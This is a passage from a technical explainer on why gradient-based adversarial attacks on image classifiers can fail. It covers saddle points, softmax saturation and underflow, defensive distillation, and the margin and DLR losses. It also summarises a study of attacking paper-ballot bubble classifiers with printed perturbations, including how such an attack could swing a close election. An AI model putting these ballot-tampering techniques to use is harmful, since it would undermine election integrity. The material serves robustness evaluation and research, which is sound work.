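At a stationary point the first term on the right is zero, so the gradient at the displaced point has the same direction as Hd. Multiplying by H scales the component of d along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, which increases the relative size of the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Power iteration repeats the multiplication, rescaling the result to length one each time. For example, with eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5, two rounds turn (0.6, 0.8) into about (0.997, 0.083), close to the top eigenvector (1,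 0). Li and colleagues' approximation uses a single round.

Plain power iteration fails at the saddle because the eigenvalues, 2 and −2, are equal in size. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), the iteration alternates between (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) forever. If the negative eigenvalue were −3, it would converge to x₂, the worst direction for the attacker. With the original eigenvalues, replacing Hd with Hd + 2d fixes the problem by raising them to 4 and 0, and the iteration then reaches (1, 0) in one round.

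Another remedy is the Lanczos algorithm, which combines d, Hd, H²d and so on instead of keeping only the latest product. To study poisoned training data, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses it to find the top eigenvectors of an input Hessian with 3,072 dimensions without forming the matrix.

Ordinary gradient ascent includes a shift of this kind. Near the saddle, a raw step of size η takes a displacement x to x + ηHx, which is a step of power iteration on the shifted matrix I + ηH. With η = 0.05, this multiplies x₁ by 1.1 and x₂ by 0.9. PGD with a random start therefore already follows the upward curvature near a saddle, and a specialized attack can mainly reduce the number of steps.

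### Averaging over noise

The gradient at a single displaced point depends heavily on the random displacement d. Li and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many Gaussian displacements, take a fixed-length step in the resulting direction, project the result onto the perturbation budget, and repeat.

Averaging gradients over nearby points reduces the noise, but near an exact stationary point it can also cancel the useful part of the gradient. At the saddle, for example, the gradient of the loss is (0.2, 0) at (0.1, 0) and (−0.2, 0) at (−0.1, 0), so the two average to zero. The average is the gradient of a blurred loss, in which each point takes the mean value of its surroundings, and the centre of a symmetric saddle is still stationary after blurring. With a finite number of samples, the gradients never cancel perfectly, and the attack rescales whatever remains to full length, so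 it in effect steps in a random direction.

Averaging gradients over random noise is more useful where the margin changes differently on opposite sides of the point. Suppose the margin is 0.04 − max(0, x₁ − 0.2), which is flat at the origin and falls once x₁ passes 0.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 passes that threshold about 2.3% of the time. Those samples all have the same nonzero gradient and the rest have zero gradient, so the average is small but gives the attacker the right direction. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the second-order term ½rᵀHr would not have helped the attacker find it.

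### The MNIST results of 2019

Li and colleagues compared the attack with PGD on MNIST networks, using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and an ℓ2 budget of 4.0. The defences included TRADES and ensemble adversarial training. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made against other networks to the training data.

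| Training method | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | Accuracy under the second-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 alternating | 73.2% | 18.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial, ℓ∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |

An ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. Mądry and colleagues had remarked that changes of this size can mislead people too. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their attack with a budget of 2.0, which left 41.04% accuracy. They gave no PGD result at that budget, so the two attacks can't be compared there. They saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to its larger number of input dimensions.

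They argued that the solution to the min-max problem of adversarial training is a saddle point, so the input gradient should vanish there. But that solution minimizes the loss over the weights and maximizes it over the input, which is different from a saddle of the loss as a function of the input alone. A maximum over the norm ball often lies on the ball's edge, where the gradient needn't be zero. If it lies inside, it is a local maximum of the loss, and the Hessian there has no direction of positive curvature.

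They also claimed, more loosely, that adversarial training flattens the loss around ordinary images. Their measurements support this, since gradients during a PGD attack were much smaller on the TRADES network than on an ordinarily trained one.

### Was the gradient zero, or was PGD weak?

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that the gradient was small but not zero at most of the images. Their formula for PGD has no random start, so PGD could not have changed an image where the gradient was zero. Yet it lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy from 98.8% to 92.8%. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was 92.5% after PGD and 91.3% after the second-order attack, hardly a difference. But a zero gradient at the original image would have stopped PGD under either budget. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise describes the gradients of an adversarially trained network as small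 but correct at realistic inputs, and as curving away just outside them.

Other tests found the same gap using the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the model outputs. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) attacked Mądry and colleagues' published network with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The network's accuracy was 88% under an iterative gradient attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack. The median distance to the adversarial examples was 4.8 for the gradient attack and 1.4 for the Boundary Attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a similar network and attacked it with a budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

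Badly chosen PGD settings seem to explain only part of this gap. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) ran two versions of PGD on one ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, with ten restarts each and an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. The version in Foolbox, a library of attacks, left 88.9% accuracy. The paper's own version, with 200 steps, left 68.8%, and the best of its other gradient attacks left 63.9%. The Boundary Attack left 18.2%, so the better gradient attacks closed roughly a third of the gap.

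Tramèr and Boneh discuss Li and colleagues' explanation directly. Small gradients, they object, don't explain why gradient attacks work so well under the ℓ∞ budget that the network trained against. Their own explanation comes from the network's first layer. As Mądry and colleagues had already noticed, adversarial training had reduced that layer to a few thresholding filters, which output zero until a pixel passes a certain brightness. In Tramèr and Boneh's analysis these filters compute

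max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7))

where x is the brightness of one pixel and α is a constant. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3 rarely takes a pixel across either threshold. Within those limits the loss is flat but smooth, and PGD copes with it. An ℓ2 attack may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, which would switch some filters on. But at a black pixel nearly every one of these filters is off and has a slope of exactly zero, so the gradient contains no information about which pixels to brighten.

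This is a plateau inside part of the network. The overall gradient isn't zero, because other filters with small weights still contribute a little, but it lacks the part that matters most. A random start doesn't help much, because a step of length 2.0 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by about 0.07, far short of the threshold.

Li and colleagues' attack likely worked because its noise pushes some pixels past the threshold, where the attacker can detect their slopes. The second-order formula probably isn't the reason, because the Hessian of an inactive filter is also zero. This is an inference, since none of these other tests reran the attack.

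Masking of this kind can make the less robust of two models look more robust. Tramèr and Boneh found that under ℓ2 PGD, their ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy, while one trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks had 74.7%. Under the strongest ℓ2 attack for each image, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 11.3% and the ℓ2-trained network's was 71.8%.

The thresholds may also explain why the result differs on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values and a fixed brightness threshold would be a much less useful defence. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also found no gap in the Boundary Attack's favour there. On its ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, PGD left 59.0% accuracy and the Boundary Attack left 65.5%.

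### Where a ReLU network's curvature comes from

Because a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, the Hessian of every logit is zero except at the kinks between regions. The same holds for the margin. If the margin's gradient is zero at a point inside a region, it is zero throughout that region, which makes the region a plateau. A smooth saddle like 0.04 − x₁² + x₂² can't occur in such a network. The closest equivalent is

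0.04 − |x₁| + |x₂|

which has its saddle at a kink. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to zero at the kink itself, so it reports a zero gradient at the origin, but any displacement that changes both coordinates brings back slopes of full size.

The cross-entropy loss is curved even so, because softmax is curved. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, and let p be the list of class probabilities. Inside a region, the Hessian of the loss is

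H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any direction v, vᵀHv is the variance, under the network's own probabilities, of the rates at which the logits change along v. A variance is never negative, so no direction has negative curvature. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved this for ReLU networks and called the attacker's problem "saddle-free" almost everywhere. They add that the loss as a whole isn't convex, because the kinks between regions can still bend it downwards.

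With only two classes, the gradient of the loss is a non-zero multiple of the margin's gradient. Both can be zero only on a plateau, where the Hessian is also zero, so a second-order attack has no direction to move in.

With three or more classes, the loss can have a stationary point even in a linear model. Suppose the logits are 0.1 for "cat", x₁ for "dog" and −x₁ for "bird", and the input is a cat at x₁ = 0. Raising x₁ makes "dog" more likely and "bird" less likely by the same amount, so the slope of the loss is zero. The loss still rises in both directions, with a curvature of 0.64, and the label changes once x₁ moves by more than 0.1 either way. A targeted attack that compares only "cat" and "dog" has a nonzero slope at this point, so it doesn't get stuck.

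### Newton steps

Some second-order attacks instead multiply the gradient g by the inverse of the Hessian H, as Newton's method does, to get the step H⁻¹g. This step is zero when g is zero, so these attacks stall wherever FGSM does.

Second-order attacks have a mixed record elsewhere. Yao and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 79.46% accuracy. An ℓ2 gradient step of length 1.2 cut its accuracy to 12.37%, while a Newton step of the same length cut it only to 22.93%. They offer two reasons. First, the rank of the Hessian, the number of independent directions in which it shows any curvature, is at most the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 that is ten out of 3,072 directions, which makes inverting the matrix numerically unreliable. Second, raising the loss isn't the same as moving towards the decision boundary. Another drawback for an attacker is that Newton's formula divides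 by the eigenvalues, which shortens the step most in the directions where the loss curves upwards fastest.

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids inverting H by approximating H⁻¹g as a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on, estimating each product from a difference between gradients. The paper reports that its attack, repeated over several steps, outperformed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of Auto-PGD, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The repetition may partly explain why this result disagrees with that of Yao and colleagues. *SORA* (2026) uses second-order attacks in fast adversarial training, which tries to limit the computation needed for each training attack.

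### A usable Hessian from smoothing

An attacker who wants curvature information about the logits themselves has to smooth out the kinks first. One way is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version of the same function:

(1/β) log(1 + exp(βt))

A larger β gives a sharper bend. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) argue that smoothing the bend in each unit separately gives poor control over how much each nearby input contributes to the result. They instead average the network's output over Gaussian displacements δ of the input.

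Averaging the Hessians at the displaced points would be useless, because each of them is zero. Torop and colleagues prove that the Hessian of the blurred function f can be computed from gradients alone. When every pixel's noise is independent with standard deviation σ, it is the average of

δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²

This also avoids the cancellation that affects averaged gradients, because reversing δ at the saddle also reverses the gradient, and their product keeps its sign. For the kinked margin 0.04 − |x₁| + |x₂| with σ = 0.1, the formula gives a curvature of about −8 along x₁ and 8 along x₂, so x₁ is the direction to attack.

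A network's developer can also choose smooth units from the start. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends. Across several architectures, datasets and forms of adversarial training, robustness was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Gentler bends limited what the network could represent, and sharper ones increased the curvature of the loss.

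Torop and colleagues tried the smoothed Hessian in a one-shot ℓ2 attack on ordinary networks. On MNIST at a distance of 1.25, a step along the plain gradient left 18.5% of the predicted labels unchanged. A step along the smoothed gradient left 11.3% unchanged, and adding the smoothed Hessian lowered this to 10.5%. Most of the improvement came from smoothing the gradient, but these attacks started at ordinary images, where the gradient was already informative. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.0, adding the Hessian made the attack weaker. It left 4.5% of labels unchanged, while the smoothed gradient alone left none.

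## Why can a very confident model report a gradient of zero?

The gradient at a stationary point is zero even in exact arithmetic, but a very confident model's exact gradient may only be tiny, and the computer rounds it to zero. The logits still contain the information the attacker needs, but the softmax and cross-entropy loss remove it from the gradient during backpropagation. A different loss function can often recover it.

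### From the logits back to the input

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −Z_y + log Σ_j exp(Z_j)

Its derivative with respect to each logit is

∂L/∂Z_k = p_k − 1 for the true class, and p_k for every other class

This is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the toy cat it is (−0.463, 0.398, 0.066). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the input gradient of its logit. Those input gradients are (3, 1) for "cat", (1, 4) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "bird", which gives the (−0.99, 1.13) found earlier.

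The entries of the logit gradient always sum to zero, so the input gradient also equals

∇L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(Z_i − Z_y)

Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. When the model gives the true class almost all the probability, every term shrinks toward zero, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

A model can be very confident about an image that is close to the decision boundary. Multiplying all the toy logits by 100 changes no labels, but it raises the cat's probability from 0.54 to within 10⁻¹³ of 1. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, point out that large weights have this effect, since multiplying a layer's weights by a constant widens the gaps between its outputs by the same factor. Ordinary training pushes toward wider gaps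 because they lower the loss even on images that the network already labels correctly.

### Gaps of 5, 20 and 110

With two classes, let Δ be the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. The wrong class has probability q = e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ), and the exact gradient with respect to the two logits is (−q, q). The table compares this gradient with the one computed in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks.

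| Gap | q | Exact gradient | 32-bit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | (−0.0067, 0.0067) | (−0.0067, 0.0067) |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (−2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹) | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | (−1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸) | (0, 0) |

At a gap of 5 the gradient is small, but this doesn't hurt FGSM or ℓ∞ PGD because they use only the gradient's signs. An ℓ2 attack is slightly more vulnerable to small gradients because it squares each entry to compute the gradient's length, and the square of 10⁻²⁵ rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

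At a gap of 20, one of the two terms becomes zero. The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so the softmax denominator, 1 + 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, rounds to exactly 1. The true class's probability is then computed as 1, and subtracting its label, also 1, leaves zero. The wrong class's probability remains nonzero because floating-point formats store an exponent with each number and can represent 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ accurately on its own. The attacker therefore gets the gradient of the wrong class's logit alone instead of the gradient of the difference between the logits.

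A gradient that is missing one term can point the wrong way. In the toy classifier without "bird", multiplying the other two logits by 66.7 gives the cat at (0.6, 0.3) a gap of 20 without moving the boundary. The correct gradient is proportional to (−2, 3), and FGSM with ε = 0.08 still changes the label if it uses that gradient. Without the cat's term, the gradient is proportional to (1, 4), so FGSM raises both pixels and reaches (0.68, 0.38), which the model still labels "cat". The gap there is 14.7, small enough that both terms are nonzero, so a second step would go in the right direction.

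Losing a term is harmless if the two logits are negatives of each other. Their gradients are then also negatives of each other, so the remaining term's gradient still points in the right direction.

At a gap of 110, q is smaller than the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, 2⁻¹⁴⁹ (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵), so it rounds to zero, and so does the gradient. This is called underflow. FGSM then returns the original image, as it does at a true stationary point. A random start rarely helps, because it would have to lower the gap from 110 to about 100 before the first gradient step.

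### Checking the thresholds

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) puts the gap at which the gradient underflows at about 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. These are the natural logarithms of 2²⁴, 2¹⁴⁹ and 2¹⁰⁷⁴, the reciprocals of the smallest positive number in each format, so the figures are correct if underflow is defined as falling below that number.

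In practice the thresholds can be slightly higher or noticeably lower. Computers normally round to the nearest number they can represent, so a value more than half the smallest positive number rounds up, which raises each threshold by 0.69. Subnormals, the numbers at the very bottom of the range, have fewer significant digits and slow down some processors. Many systems replace them with zero, which lowers the thresholds by a larger amount. The last column of the table gives the thresholds on these systems.

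| Format | One term disappears | Full underflow | Full underflow without subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 | 87.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 | 708.4 |

The loss also rounds to zero past the first threshold, because the logarithm of a denominator of exactly 1 is zero. This is a particular problem for Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when the loss stops rising. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss is zero for every image with a gap between 17 and 100, so the algorithm can't detect that a step has narrowed the gap from 90 to 30.

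### Defensive distillation

The best-known historical case is defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed. It trains two networks with the same architecture:

1. Train the first network with a softened softmax, which divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Run the first network on the training images and record its probabilities. These soft labels replace the original ones.
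3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Discard the first network, and use the second with an ordinary softmax that doesn't divide by T.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Suppose T is 100 and the soft label for some image corresponds to a gap of 5 between logits after division by T. To reproduce that label during training, the second network needs a gap of 500 between its raw logits. The last step removes the division by T, so the gap stays at 500 when the network is used, and the gradient underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

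According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own three attacks, one for each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. The attacks worked on the logits directly. To reach a target class t, they minimized

max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ)

where κ is the lead that the target's logit must have before the attack stops trying to increase it.

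They also tested the defence with high-confidence adversarial examples, which correspond to a large κ. Examples made on an ordinary network fooled the distilled one too. This test uses no gradient from the distilled network, so it is independent evidence that distillation had hidden the adversarial examples from earlier attacks without removing them.

### Rescaling the logits or changing the target

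The simplest repair is to divide the logits by a constant before the softmax, using the loss L(Z/T, y). The input gradient becomes

(1/T) Σ_{i≠y} p_i′ ∇(Z_i − Z_y)

where p_i′ is the probability computed from the divided logits. This keeps every class in the calculation, but someone has to choose T. If it is too small, the softmax stays saturated. If it is too large, the probabilities become nearly equal, and a class with no chance of winning influences the step almost as much as the closest rival.

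Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. With the original logits (division by 1), almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits, with the same attack and the same network, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Lee and Chandrakasan compared rescaling with another repair, which uses the second most likely class, t, as the target in the cross-entropy loss. The attacker lowers −log p_t, whose gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label for t. With two classes and a logit gap of 110, this gradient is (1, −1). Its entries are as large as they can be, and it points in the same direction as the margin's gradient.

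This generally worked better than rescaling in the paper's tests on undefended networks with ordinary training. On one CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 4/255, it lowered accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. On a larger network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 19.78% to 3.36% under FGSM and from 2.02% to 0.40% under PGD. FGSM improved more than PGD, presumably because PGD already has more chances to leave the saturated region.

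Their results also support the link with large weights. The repair lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points when the network was trained without a penalty on large weights, and by 4.48 points when it was trained with one.

### The margin loss and DLR

The margin loss leaves out the softmax altogether:

L_margin = max_{i≠y} Z_i − Z_y

The gradient of the logit-difference loss is ∇(Z_j − Z_y), where j is the closest rival to the correct class y. It contains no probability that could shrink to zero. However, the loss ignores every class except these two, and the rival can change from one step to the next.

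The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, which Croce and Hein saw as a remaining weakness, since an extreme scale could in principle cause masking again. Their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, removes the scale:

L_DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the toy cat the loss is −0.3/2.1, or −0.14. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding a constant to each doesn't change it. While the label is correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0. Because of the denominator, the attacker raises the loss by bringing the second logit close to the first while keeping the third far below. DLR ignores all logits beyond these three.

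Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 defended models. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss, and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

The three losses gave similar results on most of the 43 models but very different results on some. On the Atzmon network, which has 81.30% accuracy on ordinary images, all seven attacks that used cross-entropy left accuracy at 78.94%. The best attack with the margin loss left it at about 40%, and the best with DLR at about 44%. The gap was even wider on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, where cross-entropy never brought accuracy below 85% and both alternatives brought it below 1%. These accuracies alone don't show that saturation caused the gap on the second network, since the loss also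 affects which direction the attack takes.

### MIFPE and T-MIFPE

Yu and Xu wanted a loss that avoids underflow and still uses every logit. Their MIFPE loss, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", chooses the scale separately for each image at each step:

L_MIFPE = L(T · Z/Δ, y), with T = 1

Δ is again the gap between the two largest logits, so the rescaled gap is always 1. Gaps of 110 and 0.3 both become 1, which is too small to saturate the softmax.

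The software must treat Δ as a constant when it differentiates. With two classes, the rescaled gap is 1 at every correctly classified input, so the loss is the same at all of them and its true derivative is zero. Holding Δ fixed gives a gradient of (T/Δ) · q_T · ∇(Z_other − Z_y), where q_T = 1/(1 + e^T). This gradient points in the same direction as the margin's gradient and is large enough for the attack to use.

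Yu and Xu set T to 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived a value from theory and called the result T-MIFPE. They look for the scale that makes the coefficient of the closest rival's term as large as possible, on the grounds that a rounding error then matters least. While the attack hasn't yet succeeded, the best value t* satisfies

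t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

Here B is the sum of exp(t*(Z_j − Z_(1))/Δ) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by Z_j − Z_(1). Because t* appears on both sides, the equation must be solved numerically. With two classes it reduces to t* = 1 + e^−t*, which gives about 1.28, close to the earlier choice of 1. Once the image is misclassified, the method instead sets the scale as high as it can without letting the true class's probability underflow, and never below 1.

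They compared the losses using PGD with 100 steps and momentum. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or slightly less. MMA is a form of adversarial training designed to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 steps.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
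| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Large adversarially trained network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On the Atzmon network, where underflow certainly occurs, the simple margin loss does as well as the newer losses. Elsewhere, MIFPE improves on the margin loss by about one percentage point and comes close to AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. T-MIFPE improves on MIFPE by at most 0.2 points on any model tested and is slightly worse on both ImageNet models. On the MMA network, every loss leaves the model's accuracy at least 7 points higher than AutoAttack does, so something other than the loss must be limiting the attack.

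### Is rounding really the cause?

Underflow explains the Atzmon network's zero gradients well. Yu and Xu plotted the network's gaps on a scale running into the thousands and found most of them above the 32-bit threshold. Gaps in the thousands would underflow in 64-bit arithmetic too, so the extra precision would not fix the attack.

Yu and Xu's explanation is less convincing for ordinary adversarially trained models. On a TRADES network the gaps never exceeded 10, which is too small to cause underflow, and they attribute the remaining overestimate to rounding errors. Their evidence is that the estimated rounding error and the measured robust accuracy are both lowest when T is about 1. But they also ran the attack in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and found that accuracy under ordinary PGD barely changed. They concluded that higher precision is not a practical remedy, but the result is also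 evidence against their diagnosis. If rounding errors were weakening the attack, it should have been stronger in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes those errors trillions of times smaller than 16-bit arithmetic does.

The theory behind T-MIFPE has a related weakness, which is that it assumes the same maximum rounding error for numbers of any size. In floating-point arithmetic, the error mostly shrinks in proportion to the number, so a small gradient can be as accurate as a large one. The main exception is subtracting 1 from a probability close to 1, which caused the problem at a gap of 20.

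A more likely reason for the improvement is that T also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. When the gaps are small, the softmax spreads its probability over many classes, and MIFPE shifts more of the weight to the closest wrong classes. Yu and Xu tested the effect of the number of classes by increasing the scale until all but a chosen number underflowed. The attack was stronger when more classes remained, and they concluded that the margin loss and DLR are weaker because they discard logits. But the larger scale also changed the weights of the remaining classes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discarding logits.

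### Zero gradients in ballot scanners

Carlini and Wagner's example involved a defence, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in undefended models. These models classify whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The attacker in this study controls the printing of ballots and wants to print bubbles that look empty to a person but that the scanner counts as marked.

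A low success rate would be enough to change a close election. Suppose one candidate leads 41.5% to 39.5% and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If a tenth of the altered bubbles fool the scanner, and 30% of voters whose ballots it rejects for having two marks submit them anyway, the trailing candidate wins 40.7% to about 40.3%. A robust accuracy of 90% would therefore offer little protection.

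The researchers collected 42,679 greyscale images of bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels, of which 7,250 were filled in. A second training set added 423,703 artificial swatches, which are patterns of noise designed to lie near the limit of what an optical scanner counts as a mark. The researchers trained six types of model on each set: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws a single flat boundary between the classes; a small convolutional network called SimpleCNN; two deeper convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20; and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins. None of these models is known to be used in real voting equipment. All the models trained on plain bubbles labelled at least 99.9% of new ones correctly.

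To look for zero gradients, they ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marks and 500 empty bubbles. They counted a gradient as zero only if its largest entry was exactly 0.0. The table shows how many images had a zero gradient at the first step.

| Model | Training images | Marks, of 500 | Empty bubbles, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Plain bubbles | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Plain bubbles | 500 | 0 |
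| ResNet-20 | Plain bubbles | 500 | 500 |
| SVM | Bubbles and swatches | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Bubbles and swatches | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles and swatches | 23 | 156 |

The models' confidence fits this pattern. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 for both marks and empty bubbles. SimpleCNN did the same for marks, but for empty bubbles it gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, which 32-bit arithmetic can store. Training ResNet-20 on swatches, which are harder to classify, made it less certain, and most of its gradients were no longer zero.

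Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax by working through the last layer of ResNet-20 by hand for two similar swatches. The first swatch had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8, and both its second probability and its gradient came out as zero. The second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of 36.6, and its gradient was not zero.

The first gap is below the standard 32-bit threshold of 103.3. Its wrong-class probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, a subnormal number that the format can represent, so the zero result suggests that the system replaced subnormals with zero. The second swatch is missing one term because its true-class probability rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its two logits are nearly equal and opposite, so losing the term probably did little harm.

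The researchers also blame TensorFloat-32, a faster format that the software uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia chips. It keeps fewer digits than the ordinary 32-bit format but has the same range of exponents, so it makes the logits less accurate without making underflow in the softmax much more likely. They didn't test 64-bit arithmetic, but a gap of 97.8 would be far below its threshold for underflow.

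They believed they were the first to observe such zeros in undefended classifiers, but Lee and Chandrakasan had described the same problem in ordinarily trained networks five years earlier. The ballot study shows a more extreme form of it.

### Repairing the attack on the ballot models

Mahmood and colleagues chose DLR to fix this but had to change it, because a two-class model has no third-largest logit for the denominator. If they had used the second-largest instead, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified image, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient zero. They kept only the numerator, which turns DLR into the margin loss. Unlike DLR, the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, but this hardly matters for an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

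They then ran Auto-PGD with both losses on 500 marks and 500 empty bubbles. The table includes a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. No model can have a true robust accuracy above zero at that budget, so any higher measured figure means the attack failed.

| Model | Training images | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Margin, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Margin, 255/255 |
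|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Bubbles and swatches | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Bubbles and swatches | 82.5% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Bubbles and swatches | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles and swatches | 30.4% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Plain bubbles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CaiT | Bubbles and swatches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | Bubbles and swatches | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

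The number of zero gradients is a poor guide to how much an attack overstates robustness. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles had a zero gradient on every image, but neither the original nor the repaired attack found adversarial examples at 8/255. Its accuracy under the repaired attack was 92.1% at 32/255. The version trained with swatches had zero gradients on only 179 of 1,000 images, but the repair made a large difference. At 4/255, its accuracy was 16.8% with the cross-entropy loss and zero with the margin loss.

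On that second ResNet-20, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left 16.6% of images correctly classified at every budget. That is close to the 17.9% of images with zero gradients, so the two groups may largely overlap. Auto-PGD did worse as the budget grew, leaving 64.7% correctly classified at 16/255. Its first steps are twice the budget, and a large step may move an image deeper into the saturated region, where the loss no longer provides a useful gradient for getting back out.

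One result doesn't fit the diagnosis. On ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles, FGSM with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 50.0% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255, almost exactly matching the repaired attack. In the PGD test, the gradient was zero on all 1,000 images, so FGSM should have left them unchanged. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Finally, the researchers printed altered empty bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them back in. The printer rendered grey as patterns of black dots, which erased much of the alteration. At 16/255, a change they judged invisible on paper, the SVM misread every altered bubble, CaiT misread 86.4%, Twins 15.6% and ResNet-20 3.8%. SimpleCNN and VGG-16 misread none.

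## When does a non-zero gradient point the wrong way?

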